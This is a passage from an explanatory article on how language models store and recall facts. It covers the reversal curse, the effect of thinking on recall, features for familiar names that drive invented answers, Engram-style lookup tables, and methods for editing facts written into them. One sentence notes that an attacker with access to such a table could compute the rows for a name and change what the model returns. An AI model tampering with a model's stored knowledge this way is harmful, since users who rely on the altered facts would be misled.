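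Gemma 3 1B saw the same passages but encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't reveal the answers to a model that knows little. But a larger model has more knowledge from which to infer them. Calderon and colleagues describe how a model might work out where Oasis first played from knowing that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club that hosted new bands. With thinking switched off, the model can't write out these steps, but it might still make the same association internally. The stricter pass mark rules out lucky guesses but not an inference that the model makes every time.

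A direct control would test models on passages about invented people or events after their training, where they could succeed only by inference. The paper doesn't report such a test, so 95 to 98% is best read as an upper estimate of what the models store. Models would have to infer answers very often to account for the entire recall gap, which seems unlikely for names like Bobby Paterson's.

### Rare facts

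Models fail to recall stored facts more often when the facts are rare. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The other leading models showed the same pattern. These results suggest that large models often store rare facts but can't directly recall them, whereas earlier work had generally attributed errors on such facts to a lack of capacity.

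Another explanation is that models store rare facts more weakly. A model might store a fact well enough to complete a passage from Wikipedia but not well enough to answer four questions without the passage. Rare facts would then usually pass the encoding test and often fail the recall test, even if they differed from popular facts only in how strongly the model stored them. The leading models also pass the encoding test almost every time, so their results can't show much difference between popular and rare facts.

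If the facts are firmly stored but hard to reach, better prompting or training in how to answer questions should help the model recall them. If they are weakly stored, the model may need to see them more often. Weak storage is plausible because models in Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity experiments stored less when they saw each fact less often.

### Questions asked in reverse

Models also have trouble when a question reverses the order in which they learned a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented statements, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models then couldn't say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and they assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Similarly, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it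 named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

Calderon and colleagues found a much smaller effect, with GPT-5 scoring 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. A smaller effect is partly to be expected, because other pages may state a real fact in the opposite order, whereas the invented facts appeared in training in only one order. Even so, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions.

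The gap between direct and reverse questions largely disappeared when the questions were multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer to reverse questions.

The multiple-choice results are good evidence that the facts are stored, since a model with no relevant knowledge would mostly be guessing among four plausible options. They are weaker evidence that the model can recall each fact in both directions. For example, when a question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed, the options include "Love and Money". A model that has only learned to get from the band to its bassist can still check each option and find the one that leads to Paterson. Without the options, it has to get from Paterson to the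 band, which it may not have learned to do.

Unlike the order of the names, the wording of the question made no measurable difference. Across 104 comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall success rates between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and questions in everyday language. In older results from BERT, by contrast, a small change of wording could change the answer. Comparing overall success rates could miss cases in which each wording works for different facts.

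### How training ties a fact to its context

Controlled experiments suggest how a model can store a fact in a form it can't use to answer questions. In an earlier paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on biographies of imaginary people, then taught it to answer questions about half of them. They tested it with questions about the other half. The model had seen their biographies but no questions about them.

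When the training data included only one biography of each person, the model learned the text but couldn't answer most of the questions. When it included several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, the model answered nearly all of them. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that, with varied biographies, they could read a person's details from the model's hidden state at the name. With a single biography, many details became readable only after the text that normally came before them, because the model had in effect learned to continue a particular text rather than to connect each detail with the person.

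Training the model on varied biographies of some people also improved its answers about people who had only one biography. This suggests that variety teaches the model a more general way of storing facts, rather than just giving it extra practice on particular ones.

The order of training also affects recall. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 imaginary people, each with one six-sentence biography. In two-stage training, the model learned all the biographies first and then learned to answer questions about half of the people. In mixed training, it saw the biographies and the questions together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the other half, listing the details in the order they appeared in every biography.

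| Training | Birth date | Birth city | University | Job | Employer | Blood type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 78.9 | 47.8 | 21.7 | 19.1 | 16.4 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| Mixed | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 51.3 | 74.7 |

After either kind of training, the model could still complete at least 97% of the details in the biographies, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. With two-stage training, accuracy fell steeply for details later in the biography, apart from blood type, which is easier to guess because it has few possible values. This is probably because the model learned the birth date straight after the name, but learned the employer only after four other sentences, which a question about the employer doesn't include.

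Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the model's hidden states for questions and biographies. After two-stage training, the states differed considerably for complete biographies, but much less for biographies cut down to the name and the relevant sentence. The main obstacle therefore seems to be the other text before that sentence, not the change from a statement to a question. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but mixed training had the same advantage in a second model, Pythia (48.9% against 10.5%). Zhang and colleagues cite a similar contrast for the original biographies (88.6% against 9.7%).

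These experiments may also help explain why models have trouble recalling rare facts. A popular fact appears in many texts, with varied wording and surrounding details. A rare fact may appear in only one article and its copies, like an imaginary person with a single biography. Calderon and colleagues couldn't test this directly because they had no access to the leading models' training data. Elhelo and colleagues found evidence that models store knowledge separately for different tasks, which could add to the problem.

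### Why thinking helps

Thinking recovers many of the facts that a model can't recall directly. Some models are trained to think, while others reason step by step only when prompted. Calderon and colleagues report that, in models trained to think, thinking recovers 40 to 65% of facts that are encoded but not directly known, compared with 5 to 15% of facts that are not encoded. Their profile table gives 64% and about 17% for GPT-5, so the upper limit for facts that are not encoded is slightly above 15%.

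Thinking also helps most when recall without it is worst. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Most of these questions don't require several steps of reasoning, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think gave the right answer more consistently when they did so, which suggests that thinking does more than vary the answers and give the model more chances to be right by luck. The larger Gemma 3 models had no such training. When asked to reason step by step, they were more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right every time.

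Thinking may instead help the model work out the answer from other facts. If so, it should also help with facts the model hasn't encoded, but it helps much less with those. Calderon and colleagues therefore think that thinking mainly gives the model access to stored facts. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't decisive, because a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to work it out. The leading models also encode so much that the comparison rests on few facts, only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro.

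*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. It tested three models on two sets of questions with thinking on and off, so the weights were the same in both cases. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was right. Thinking raised this figure for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as needing several steps didn't benefit noticeably more than simple ones.

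They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. The filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit came at least partly from the length. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each extra token gives it another pass through them before it has to answer. Making the filler longer eventually stopped helping, and no amount of it matched the accuracy of real thinking.

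The content of the thinking therefore matters too. Gemini's thinking rarely contained a chain of logic, but it often mentioned related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any statement that gave the answer to the question, and showed the rest to the model with thinking off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking. The related facts seem to work like the Wikipedia passage in the encoding test, by recreating some of the context in which the model learned the answer. But the researchers left in statements that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, so part of the effect may come from the model being more likely to choose a name it has just seen.

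The model can also invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the thinking, and found that wrong final answers were more likely when some of those facts were false. Obscure questions could cause both kinds of error. But accuracy also improved when the researchers favoured attempts whose stated facts were all correct, which suggests that the false facts themselves cause some of the wrong answers.

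Models don't necessarily use reasoning well when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models trained to reason, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It found that they don't do their best reasoning by default on this task, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can improve this. Current reasoning training focuses on subjects such as mathematics and programming, where useful reasoning looks quite different from a list of related facts.

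### Hidden knowledge

A model may fail to produce some stored facts even after a very large number of attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models, then compared two ways of ranking right answers against wrong ones. One used the probability the model gave each answer. The other used a simple classifier, trained on the model's hidden states, to judge whether an answer was correct.

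The classifier ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often, by an average relative margin of about 40%. For some questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. In those cases, the hidden states seem to contain information about the answer that the model doesn't use when it generates text.

The classifier has an easier task than the model because it only has to judge answers that the researchers supply, as in a multiple-choice test. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the model could find the same answer from the question alone. The classifier might also respond to general signs that an answer is plausible, although the wrong answers it had to reject came from the model itself and were often plausible too. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may need only the right context to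 recall much of their hidden knowledge.

### Familiar names and invented answers

Models also make the opposite mistake of answering confidently when they have no relevant fact stored. Part of the cause seems to be an internal signal of whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for this signal in Gemma 2 models. They found that some features became active for names the models had stored facts about, and others for names they had not. The same features worked for several kinds of name, including those of athletes, films, cities and songs.

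The researchers then changed these features' activity to test their effects. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat version of the model refuse questions about people it could recall facts about. Strengthening the "known" features made it more likely to answer questions about names it had no facts for, and it invented the answers. The "unknown" features also reduced later layers' attention to the name. According to Geva and colleagues, attention normally extracts the answer from the name's hidden state at this step.

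Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Features that lead to a refusal appear to be active by default whenever someone asks the model a question. A familiar name activates other features that suppress the refusal. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but answers that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a familiar name, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

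The mechanism can go wrong without any interference, because a model can recognise a name without being able to recall a particular fact about the person. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he didn't write. It apparently recognised his name strongly enough to suppress the refusal, but couldn't recall any of his papers. Conversely, a model might refuse a question about an obscure person even though it has stored the answer. Calderon and colleagues' scores would largely miss such cases because they exclude refusals, although few answers were impossible to grade.

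The experiments that change the features' activity are fairly strong evidence that the features influence whether a model answers. It is less clear how many invented answers the features explain. Anthropic's account covers a small number of prompts in one model. A model can also give a false answer because it learned a false statement or confused two people with similar names.

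## Does a lookup table built into the model make retrieval more reliable?

Before a transformer can recall anything about a person, it uses several early layers to work out whom the name refers to. Conditional memory is a large table inside the model that can take over part of this work. Each input fetches a few vectors from the table, and the other rows add almost no computation. Training sets these vectors along with the rest of the weights, so the table is still parametric memory. Models with such tables do better on many tests, but their recall of obscure facts has improved much less than their reasoning.

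### Finding the best of a million keys

A feed-forward layer compares the hidden state with all its keys, so a hundred times as many keys takes about a hundred times as much computation. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample et al., 2019) introduced product-key memory, which avoids most of these comparisons by building each key from two half-keys.

Suppose the memory needs a million keys. It stores two lists of 1,000 half-keys each, and every pairing of a half-key from one list with a half-key from the other is a key with its own value. To search, the model splits the query in two and scores each half against one of the lists. A key's score is the sum of the scores of its halves. To find the 32 best keys, the model keeps the 32 best half-keys from each list, adds up the scores of their 1,024 pairings, and takes the best 32. This requires 2,000 comparisons with half-keys instead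 of a million with whole keys.

This shortcut always finds the 32 highest-scoring keys. If a half-key is outside the top 32 of its list, swapping it for any of those 32 would produce a higher-scoring key, so no key that contains it can be among the best 32 overall. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (Lin, 2026) nevertheless describes the retrieval as approximate. That is fair in the sense that the million keys can't be set independently, because changing one half-key changes 1,000 keys.

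*Memory Layers at Scale* (2025) revived this kind of memory for larger language models. Cheng and colleagues list both papers among designs that greatly increase a model's capacity with very little extra computation. The search starts from a hidden state, so the model has to compute the layers below before it can select which values to retrieve.

### How Engram looks up a phrase

Engram, which DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in January 2026, uses hashing instead of similarity. The main version, Engram-27B, has 30 blocks and looks up phrases in the 2nd and the 15th. At each token, the lookup has five steps:

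1. The model replaces the token with a standard form. Ordinary vocabularies give separate numbers to "Apple" and "apple", and Engram merges such variants, which shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It forms two short sequences that end at the current token, one with two tokens and one with three.
3. It puts each sequence through eight hash functions. Each function has its own table, so the model now has 16 row numbers.
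4. It fetches the 16 rows and joins them end to end into one vector, *e*.
5. It uses a gate to compare *e* with the current hidden state, *h*, and decide how much of *e* to use.

The gate is a number between 0 and 1:

α = σ(norm(*h*) · norm(*W*ₖ*e*) / √*d*)

Here *W*ₖ is a trained grid of numbers that turns the fetched rows into a key, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, *d* is the length of the hidden state, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model uses another trained grid to compute a value from *e* and multiplies that value by α. It then mixes in a little of the result from nearby earlier tokens and adds the total to the hidden state.

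The gate is very sensitive to small differences in similarity. In Engram-27B, *d* is 2,560, so leaving aside any scaling learned in training, a cosine similarity of 0.1 between the hidden state and key would give a gate above 0.99, while −0.1 would nearly close it.

Engram doesn't store the phrases themselves, so it can't check that a row belongs to the phrase being looked up. Every lookup returns something, even for a phrase that never appeared in training. The gate partly makes up for the missing check by testing whether the fetched content suits the context, but a wrong row that suits the context would still get through. Each gate also applies to all 16 rows together, so the model can't reject one bad row and keep the other 15.

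The three-token limit can cut off part of a name. Suppose each word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one token. The lookup at "Wales" then uses "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales", but "Diana" is too far back. The table can supply general information about the title, but attention still has to identify the person. The model also fetches the same rows at "Wales" whether the user asks about a birthplace or a marriage. A lookup can therefore help with the step that Geva and colleagues called enrichment, but later layers still have to select the right fact.

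Cheng and colleagues found that the gate typically opened at the end of familiar names and phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". They also note that the row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can start fetching rows before the model reaches the layer that needs them. When they kept a table of 100 billion parameters in a server's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor, text generation slowed by at most 2.8%.

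### Better reasoning, similar recall

The fairest way to test a table is to compare it with using the same parameters elsewhere in the model. Cheng and colleagues compared Engram-27B, which has a table, with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks called experts and the model selects a few of them for each token. Engram-27B has 55 selectable experts per layer instead of 72, and its table uses the 5.7 billion parameters this saves. Both models have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion of them for each token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model, Engram-40B, has a table of 18.5 billion parameters.

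| Test | Subject | Baseline | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | Facts about mostly obscure subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

The paper's abstract and introduction give the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but its results table and the discussion of that table give 3.0. The 3.4-point figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a related test.

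These results are some evidence against the idea that the table works mainly as a store of facts. Scores rose by 1.9 and 0.2 points on the two most direct tests of factual knowledge, but by 5 points on the reasoning test. Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gain to the early layers having less to do. At the last token of people's and places' names, the hidden states at layer 5 of Engram-27B were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the baseline. This suggests that the table lets the model recognise names earlier and leaves more layers for the rest of the problem, although similar hidden states don't prove that the layers do the same work.

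Recognizing names faster would not help much with facts that the model has barely learned, and a table doesn't make an obscure fact appear more often in the training text. A larger table didn't solve the problem either, since Engram-40B scored only 1.8 points higher on PopQA than Engram-27B despite having 12.8 billion more parameters in its table. Cheng and colleagues think Engram-40B needed more training, because its lead on the training text was still growing when training ended.

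The table helped much more with finding information in the context. In a test where the model has to find several items hidden in a long text, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 97.0%. An earlier checkpoint of Engram-27B also scored 97.0%, although it predicted text only about as well as the finished baseline, so the gain doesn't simply reflect a better model overall. The researchers suggest that because attention isn't needed to piece together common phrases, more of its capacity is available for searching the wider text.

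Moving more of a model's parameters into the table helps only up to a point. In smaller models with a fixed total size, Cheng and colleagues varied the table's share of the parameters that are idle for any given token. The loss (a measure of error in predicting text) was lowest when the table got 20 to 25% of them. In models of about 10 billion parameters, this reduced the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Models whose table had 60% of the idle parameters did only about as well as those with no table. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, similarly advise against giving a table more than half of all parameters. They also found that a table is worth adding only once a model has so many experts that adding more would bring little benefit.

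### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also tested how much Engram-27B depends on its table by setting the table's output to zero after training. The model kept 29 to 44% of its original score on tests of factual knowledge, with TriviaQA the lowest, and 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

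That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the model was never trained to work without the table, so removing it may disrupt later layers. They reported only factual knowledge and reading comprehension because they considered the results for mixed tasks too noisy. The baseline, which has no table, scored almost as well as Engram-27B on TriviaQA, so ordinary weights can store most of the same facts. Even in Engram-27B, the table may mainly identify names, while later layers may hold the facts about them. In that case, removing the table would cut off access to those facts without deleting them.

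*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader version of this test on three released models, LongCat-Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It gives the scores of all three with their tables on and off. Liu and colleagues at Meituan confirm in their own report that LongCat-Flash-Lite has over 30 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in tables of short token sequences. The details here about the other two models come from outside researchers who ran them.

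| Model | PopQA | MMLU | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 → 20.9 | 88.2 → 82.2 | 96.4 → 95.8 | 97.6 → 90.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 → 26.6 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 95.7 → 94.5 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 → 11.8 | 80.8 → 28.5 | 90.8 → 13.0 | 68.9 → 9.1 |

DeepSeek's model provides the best evidence that a table can specialise in facts. When the table was switched off, the model's PopQA score fell by more than half, while its mathematics score hardly changed. A fall in factual scores isn't enough evidence by itself. When LongCat-Flash-Lite's table was switched off, the model lost almost all its ability in mathematics and programming as well. It has no gate and averages the fetched vectors with the token's own embedding before the first layer, so switching off the table distorts the input to the whole model.

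Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, ran a similar test on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and found a larger drop of 36.8 points on PopQA. Their starting score was higher, at 52.4, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Without the table, the model still gave well-formed answers, but with the wrong facts.

They also looked at which lookups matter in DeepSeek's model, which does them in the same two blocks as Engram-27B but uses sequences of up to four tokens, so it fetches 24 rows in each block. Given the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was only 0.035 at "The", although the two-token rows fetched there had appeared about half a million times in a sample of text. The gate was between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", whose rows had appeared at most 15 times. When the researchers compressed the table to about one bit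 per number, accuracy fell by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects but by only 1.5 points on the most popular quarter.

In this model, then, the table contributes most to the recall of obscure facts. This is consistent with the small gain over the baseline on PopQA, because training may put rare facts in the table when there is one and in the experts when there isn't, with about the same overall result.

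### Shared rows

A table can't have a row for every possible phrase. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token sequences, which means many of them have to share rows.

Suppose a model uses one million different sequences and a hash function assigns each of them at random to one of 500,000 rows. The chance that a given sequence has a row to itself is

(1 − 1/500,000)^999,999 ≈ *e*⁻² ≈ 0.14

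where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. So about 86% of sequences share a row with at least one other.

Adding a second hash function with its own table of 500,000 rows gives nearly every sequence a unique combination of rows. The probability that two particular sequences share both rows is (1/500,000)², or 4 in a trillion. A million sequences form about 500 billion pairs, so only about two pairs would share both rows.

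A second function makes sequences easy to tell apart, but most still share their rows with others. About 75% share both rows, usually with different sequences in each table, and fewer than 2% share neither. With eight functions and tables of the same size, about 69% of sequences would have at least one row of their own. Training adjusts a shared row for all the sequences that use it, presumably favoring the most common one, so the content they retrieve is partly a compromise.

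Lin tested whether these collisions are harmful. He built a version of Engram that gives each of the 100,000 most frequent two-token sequences and the 100,000 most frequent three-token sequences its own row. This requires a minimal perfect hash function, which maps a fixed list of items to the same number of rows without collisions. The function also returns a row for items that aren't on the list, so the table stores a short fingerprint of each listed sequence to check for a match. All other sequences use two ordinary hash functions with 400,000 rows each. The comparison model uses two ordinary hash functions with 500,000 rows each for all sequences, and both models have exactly the same number of parameters.

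The collision-free version had an average loss of 4.4799 over three training runs, compared with 4.4809 for the ordinary one. The difference of 0.001 is far smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.0123 and 0.0082. The collision-free version also processed text 11 to 12% more slowly, mainly because of the extra checking.

Lin suggests that collisions may even help by stopping the model from fitting particular phrases too closely. In both versions, the model at first predicted better after frequent sequences than after rare ones, and later the reverse was true. This switch came earlier without collisions, but he accepts that this is only a correlation.

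The study is a single-author preprint, and it tested small models with about 185 million parameters outside the table, trained on 82 million tokens. It also provides very little evidence about factual recall, because the loss is averaged over all the text, most of which doesn't test recall, and Lin removed collisions only for frequent sequences. Rare names still shared rows, and had fewer rows to share than in the ordinary version. Collisions could therefore still damage the recall of obscure facts without noticeably changing the average loss.

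Lin's other main finding, that the gate favours frequent sequences, doesn't seem to hold for larger models. In his models this preference lasted until late in training, when the model predicted worse after frequent sequences. He calls this a mismatch, although a gate might reasonably open where prediction is difficult, since the table could help more there. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Chen and colleagues found that the gate favoured less frequent sequences in every layer and type of text they measured. Lin may have trained his models for too short a time, since their preference for frequent sequences was still shrinking at the end.

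Some table sizes can also make collisions much more common than the random calculation suggests. Liu and colleagues counted collisions over 100 training sequences for tables between 30 and 33 times the size of the vocabulary. Collisions between two-token sequences rose sharply whenever the table size was close to a whole multiple of the vocabulary size.

Their hash formula explains why. It multiplies the earlier token's number by the size of the vocabulary, adds the later token's number, and takes the remainder after division by the size of the table. If the table is exactly 30 times the size of the vocabulary, the earlier token affects the result only through its remainder after division by 30. A common word such as "of" then has just 30 rows for all the words that can come before it, while the rows for rarer words stay mostly empty. Choosing a prime table size close to the multiple didn't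 prevent the problem. Engram uses a different kind of hash function, so it may not have this weakness.

Liu and colleagues believe that collisions make learning less efficient, but their tests of model quality suggest that a few precautions are enough. Models did noticeably worse with only two-token sequences and a single hash function, but increases beyond three-token sequences and two functions made little difference.

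### Addresses that the model learns

A hash function gives unrelated addresses to "the capital of Kenya" and "Kenya's capital", even though they mean the same thing. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model learn the addresses. It multiplies the hidden state by a trained matrix and turns each resulting number into 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It then groups these bits in fours, so each group has one of 16 patterns. For each group, the patterns at the last two tokens select one of 256 rows, and the patterns at the last three select one of 4,096.

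Every combination of patterns has its own row, so no hashing is necessary. Many different texts still lead to the same row, because each group reduces the hidden state to four bits, but training can now influence which texts share a row. The disadvantage is that the address depends on the model's computation, so the computer can't work out the row from the text alone.

In models with 2 billion parameters, Lngram averaged 52.9% on five tests, compared with 52.3% for Engram and 51.5% for a mixture-of-experts baseline. Lngram beat Engram on four of the five. The evidence about knowledge is weak because the MMLU scores, which ranged from 24.4% to 26.2%, were close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. With four times as much training and a slightly different set of tests, Lngram's average gain over the baseline was only 0.4 points.

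Zheng and colleagues also added Lngram to a finished model, Qwen3-1.7B, and trained only the new part on material about driving. Scores on two driving exams rose from 50.6 to 55.7% and from 78.0 to 79.4%. But the average on five general tests fell from 72.6 to 67.0%, even though the original weights hadn't changed. Ordinary training of the whole model on the same material lowered the average less, to 69.6%. A separate table therefore doesn't protect existing knowledge if the model also reads from it when processing unrelated text.

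### Writing a fact into the table

Engram's fixed addresses make it easy to find the rows for a phrase. Someone who wants to change what a model returns for a name can calculate the row numbers from the text, without causal tracing. An attacker with access to the table could do the same.

*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) uses a built-in lookup table to store facts about individual users, such as the name of a user's cardiologist. Each fact takes about 16 rows. The system either calculates the rows' values directly or improves them in a few training steps. If a user has more than about 30 facts, it adjusts all of that user's rows together so that they don't interfere with each other.

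Li compared this with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of adjustments to a model's ordinary weights. In a model of 1.2 billion parameters, storing each user's facts with LoRA more than tripled the average loss on unrelated text. Storing them in table rows left the loss unchanged to four decimal places. Averaged over three training runs, the increase in loss was about 33,000 times as large with LoRA as with the table. This ratio compares increases in loss, although the paper's abstract presents it as a difference in memory footprint.

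The result shows the benefit of changing only rows that unrelated text rarely uses. The size of the ratio is less informative, because its denominator is close to zero and it depends on how heavily Li trained the LoRA adjustments. Instruction-tuned models did much better with LoRA. Their accuracy on questions that required some reasoning about a user's facts rose on average and fell for at most 20% of users.

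Li also proposes keeping many users' rows in one shared table. This works if the phrases that trigger the facts map to different rows. But identical phrases always map to the same rows, so two users who both ask about "my cardiologist" would need separate versions of those rows, and the system would have to swap in the right version for each request.

Correcting general knowledge is harder, because people refer to the same fact in many ways. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, an October 2026 paper, describe three obstacles:

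- **Efficacy:** two edits may need to change the same row in conflicting ways, so that one succeeds and the other fails.
- **Generalisation:** a different wording may fetch rows that the edit didn't change.
- **Specificity:** short or common sequences also occur in unrelated text, so changing their rows can affect other facts.

Their method begins like ROME, by searching for a change to the model's internal vectors that produces the new answer. EngramEdit makes this change in the memory's output at the last token of the subject's name. First, the model writes several rewordings of the fact, mainly varying the words just before the name, because these are part of the sequences that it looks up there. EngramEdit then finds one change that works for all the wordings and divides it among the rows by minimising

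‖*AU* − *B*‖² + Σ λⱼ‖*u*ⱼ‖²

*A* records which sequences each wording uses, *B* contains the change needed for each wording, and *U* contains the change *u*ⱼ to each sequence's vector. The penalty λⱼ is larger for shorter and more frequent sequences. The method solves for all the edits in a batch together, so it can find a compromise when edits share a sequence.

For the wording "The employer of Alex", the model looks up "of Alex" and "employer of Alex". In this example, the memory's output has to rise by 1, and the penalties are 0.4 for the shorter sequence and 0.1 for the longer one. The best solution raises the shorter sequence's vector by 0.19 and the longer one's by 0.74. Together they supply 0.93 of the required change, most of it through the longer sequence, which unrelated text is less likely to contain.

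Cai and colleagues tested the method on LongCat-Flash-Lite with 2,000 sequential edits. The table compares it with MoEEdit, a locate-then-edit method for mixture-of-experts models, and with simply training the vectors used at the end of the subject's name. The first three columns are percentages on CounterFact, the dataset built to test ROME. The last column is from ZsRE, another editing dataset.

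| Method | Edited prompts (efficacy) | Rewordings (generalisation) | Unrelated questions (specificity) | Unrelated questions, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 41.6 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 44.4 |
| Simple training of memory vectors | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 36.9 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 38.3 |

Simple training was just as good as EngramEdit at leaving unrelated CounterFact answers unchanged. That protection seems to come largely from changing only a few memory vectors. EngramEdit generalises better, and much of that advantage comes from the extra wordings, which make new questions more likely to contain a sequence that the method has edited. About 2% of the rewordings in the test contained none of the edited sequences for that fact, and these accounted for half of the failures. Solving for all the edits together also matters, as efficacy on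 ZsRE fell from 97.3% to 57.4% without this step.

The drop in ZsRE specificity from 41.6% to 38.3% is probably a real loss, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. MoEEdit raised the score, but Cai and colleagues note that a higher score can come from correcting wrong answers rather than preserving what the model knew. They report that EngramEdit kept most of the previously correct answers. Over 92% of its new errors on unrelated questions involved edited memory vectors, which is an example of the third obstacle.

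The edits also carried over to questions that combine several facts, provided the model reasoned step by step. With this reasoning, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method. When the model answered directly, EngramEdit did only about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Step-by-step reasoning probably helps because the model writes out the names of intermediate people and places, and each name triggers its own lookup. If so, an edit stored under "Canada" may not affect a question that mentions only Ottawa.

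To check that the edited vectors were responsible, the researchers switched off the changes for one fact at a time. The new answer largely disappeared, whereas switching off the same number of unrelated changes had no effect. This is good evidence that the new answer depends on those vectors, but it doesn't show that they stored the old fact. As Hase and colleagues found with ROME, an edit can succeed by overriding a fact stored elsewhere.

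EngramEdit's results come from one model, which has no gate. In DeepSeek's and Qwen's models, an edit would also have to pass through the gate, which may be almost closed in some contexts. Cai and colleagues derive a version for gated tables but report no tests of it. Their equations also give every sequence its own vector, although sequences can share rows in a hashed table. Changes written directly into a hashed table would also affect every other sequence that uses the same rows, including sequences the penalties don't cover.

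## How does a model search an external memory, and when does the search miss?

Engram calculates an address directly from the text. Searching a collection of documents is harder because software has to work out which of perhaps a billion passages answers the question.

### From a question to a passage

Suppose a company wants a chatbot to answer questions about its staff handbook. The usual pipeline has six steps, and the first three take place before anyone asks a question:

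1. Software splits the handbook into passages of perhaps a hundred words each.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, typically of between a few hundred and a few thousand numbers.
3. The software puts the vectors in an index, which records the passage that each one belongs to.
4. An employee asks, "Can I claim a taxi home after a late shift?", and the embedding model turns this question into a vector too.
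5. The index returns the *k* passages whose vectors best match the question's. The designer chooses *k*, which might be 5.
6. The software adds these passages to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

The search can lose the answer at several of these steps. Suppose step 1 cuts the handbook between "Staff may take a taxi home after 10 p.m." and "They can claim the cost within 30 days." The second passage no longer mentions taxis, so its vector may be far from the question's. In step 2, the embedding model compresses each passage into a single vector before any question is asked, so the vector may lose a detail that a later question depends on. And if the right passage ranks sixth when *k* is 5, the language model never receives it.

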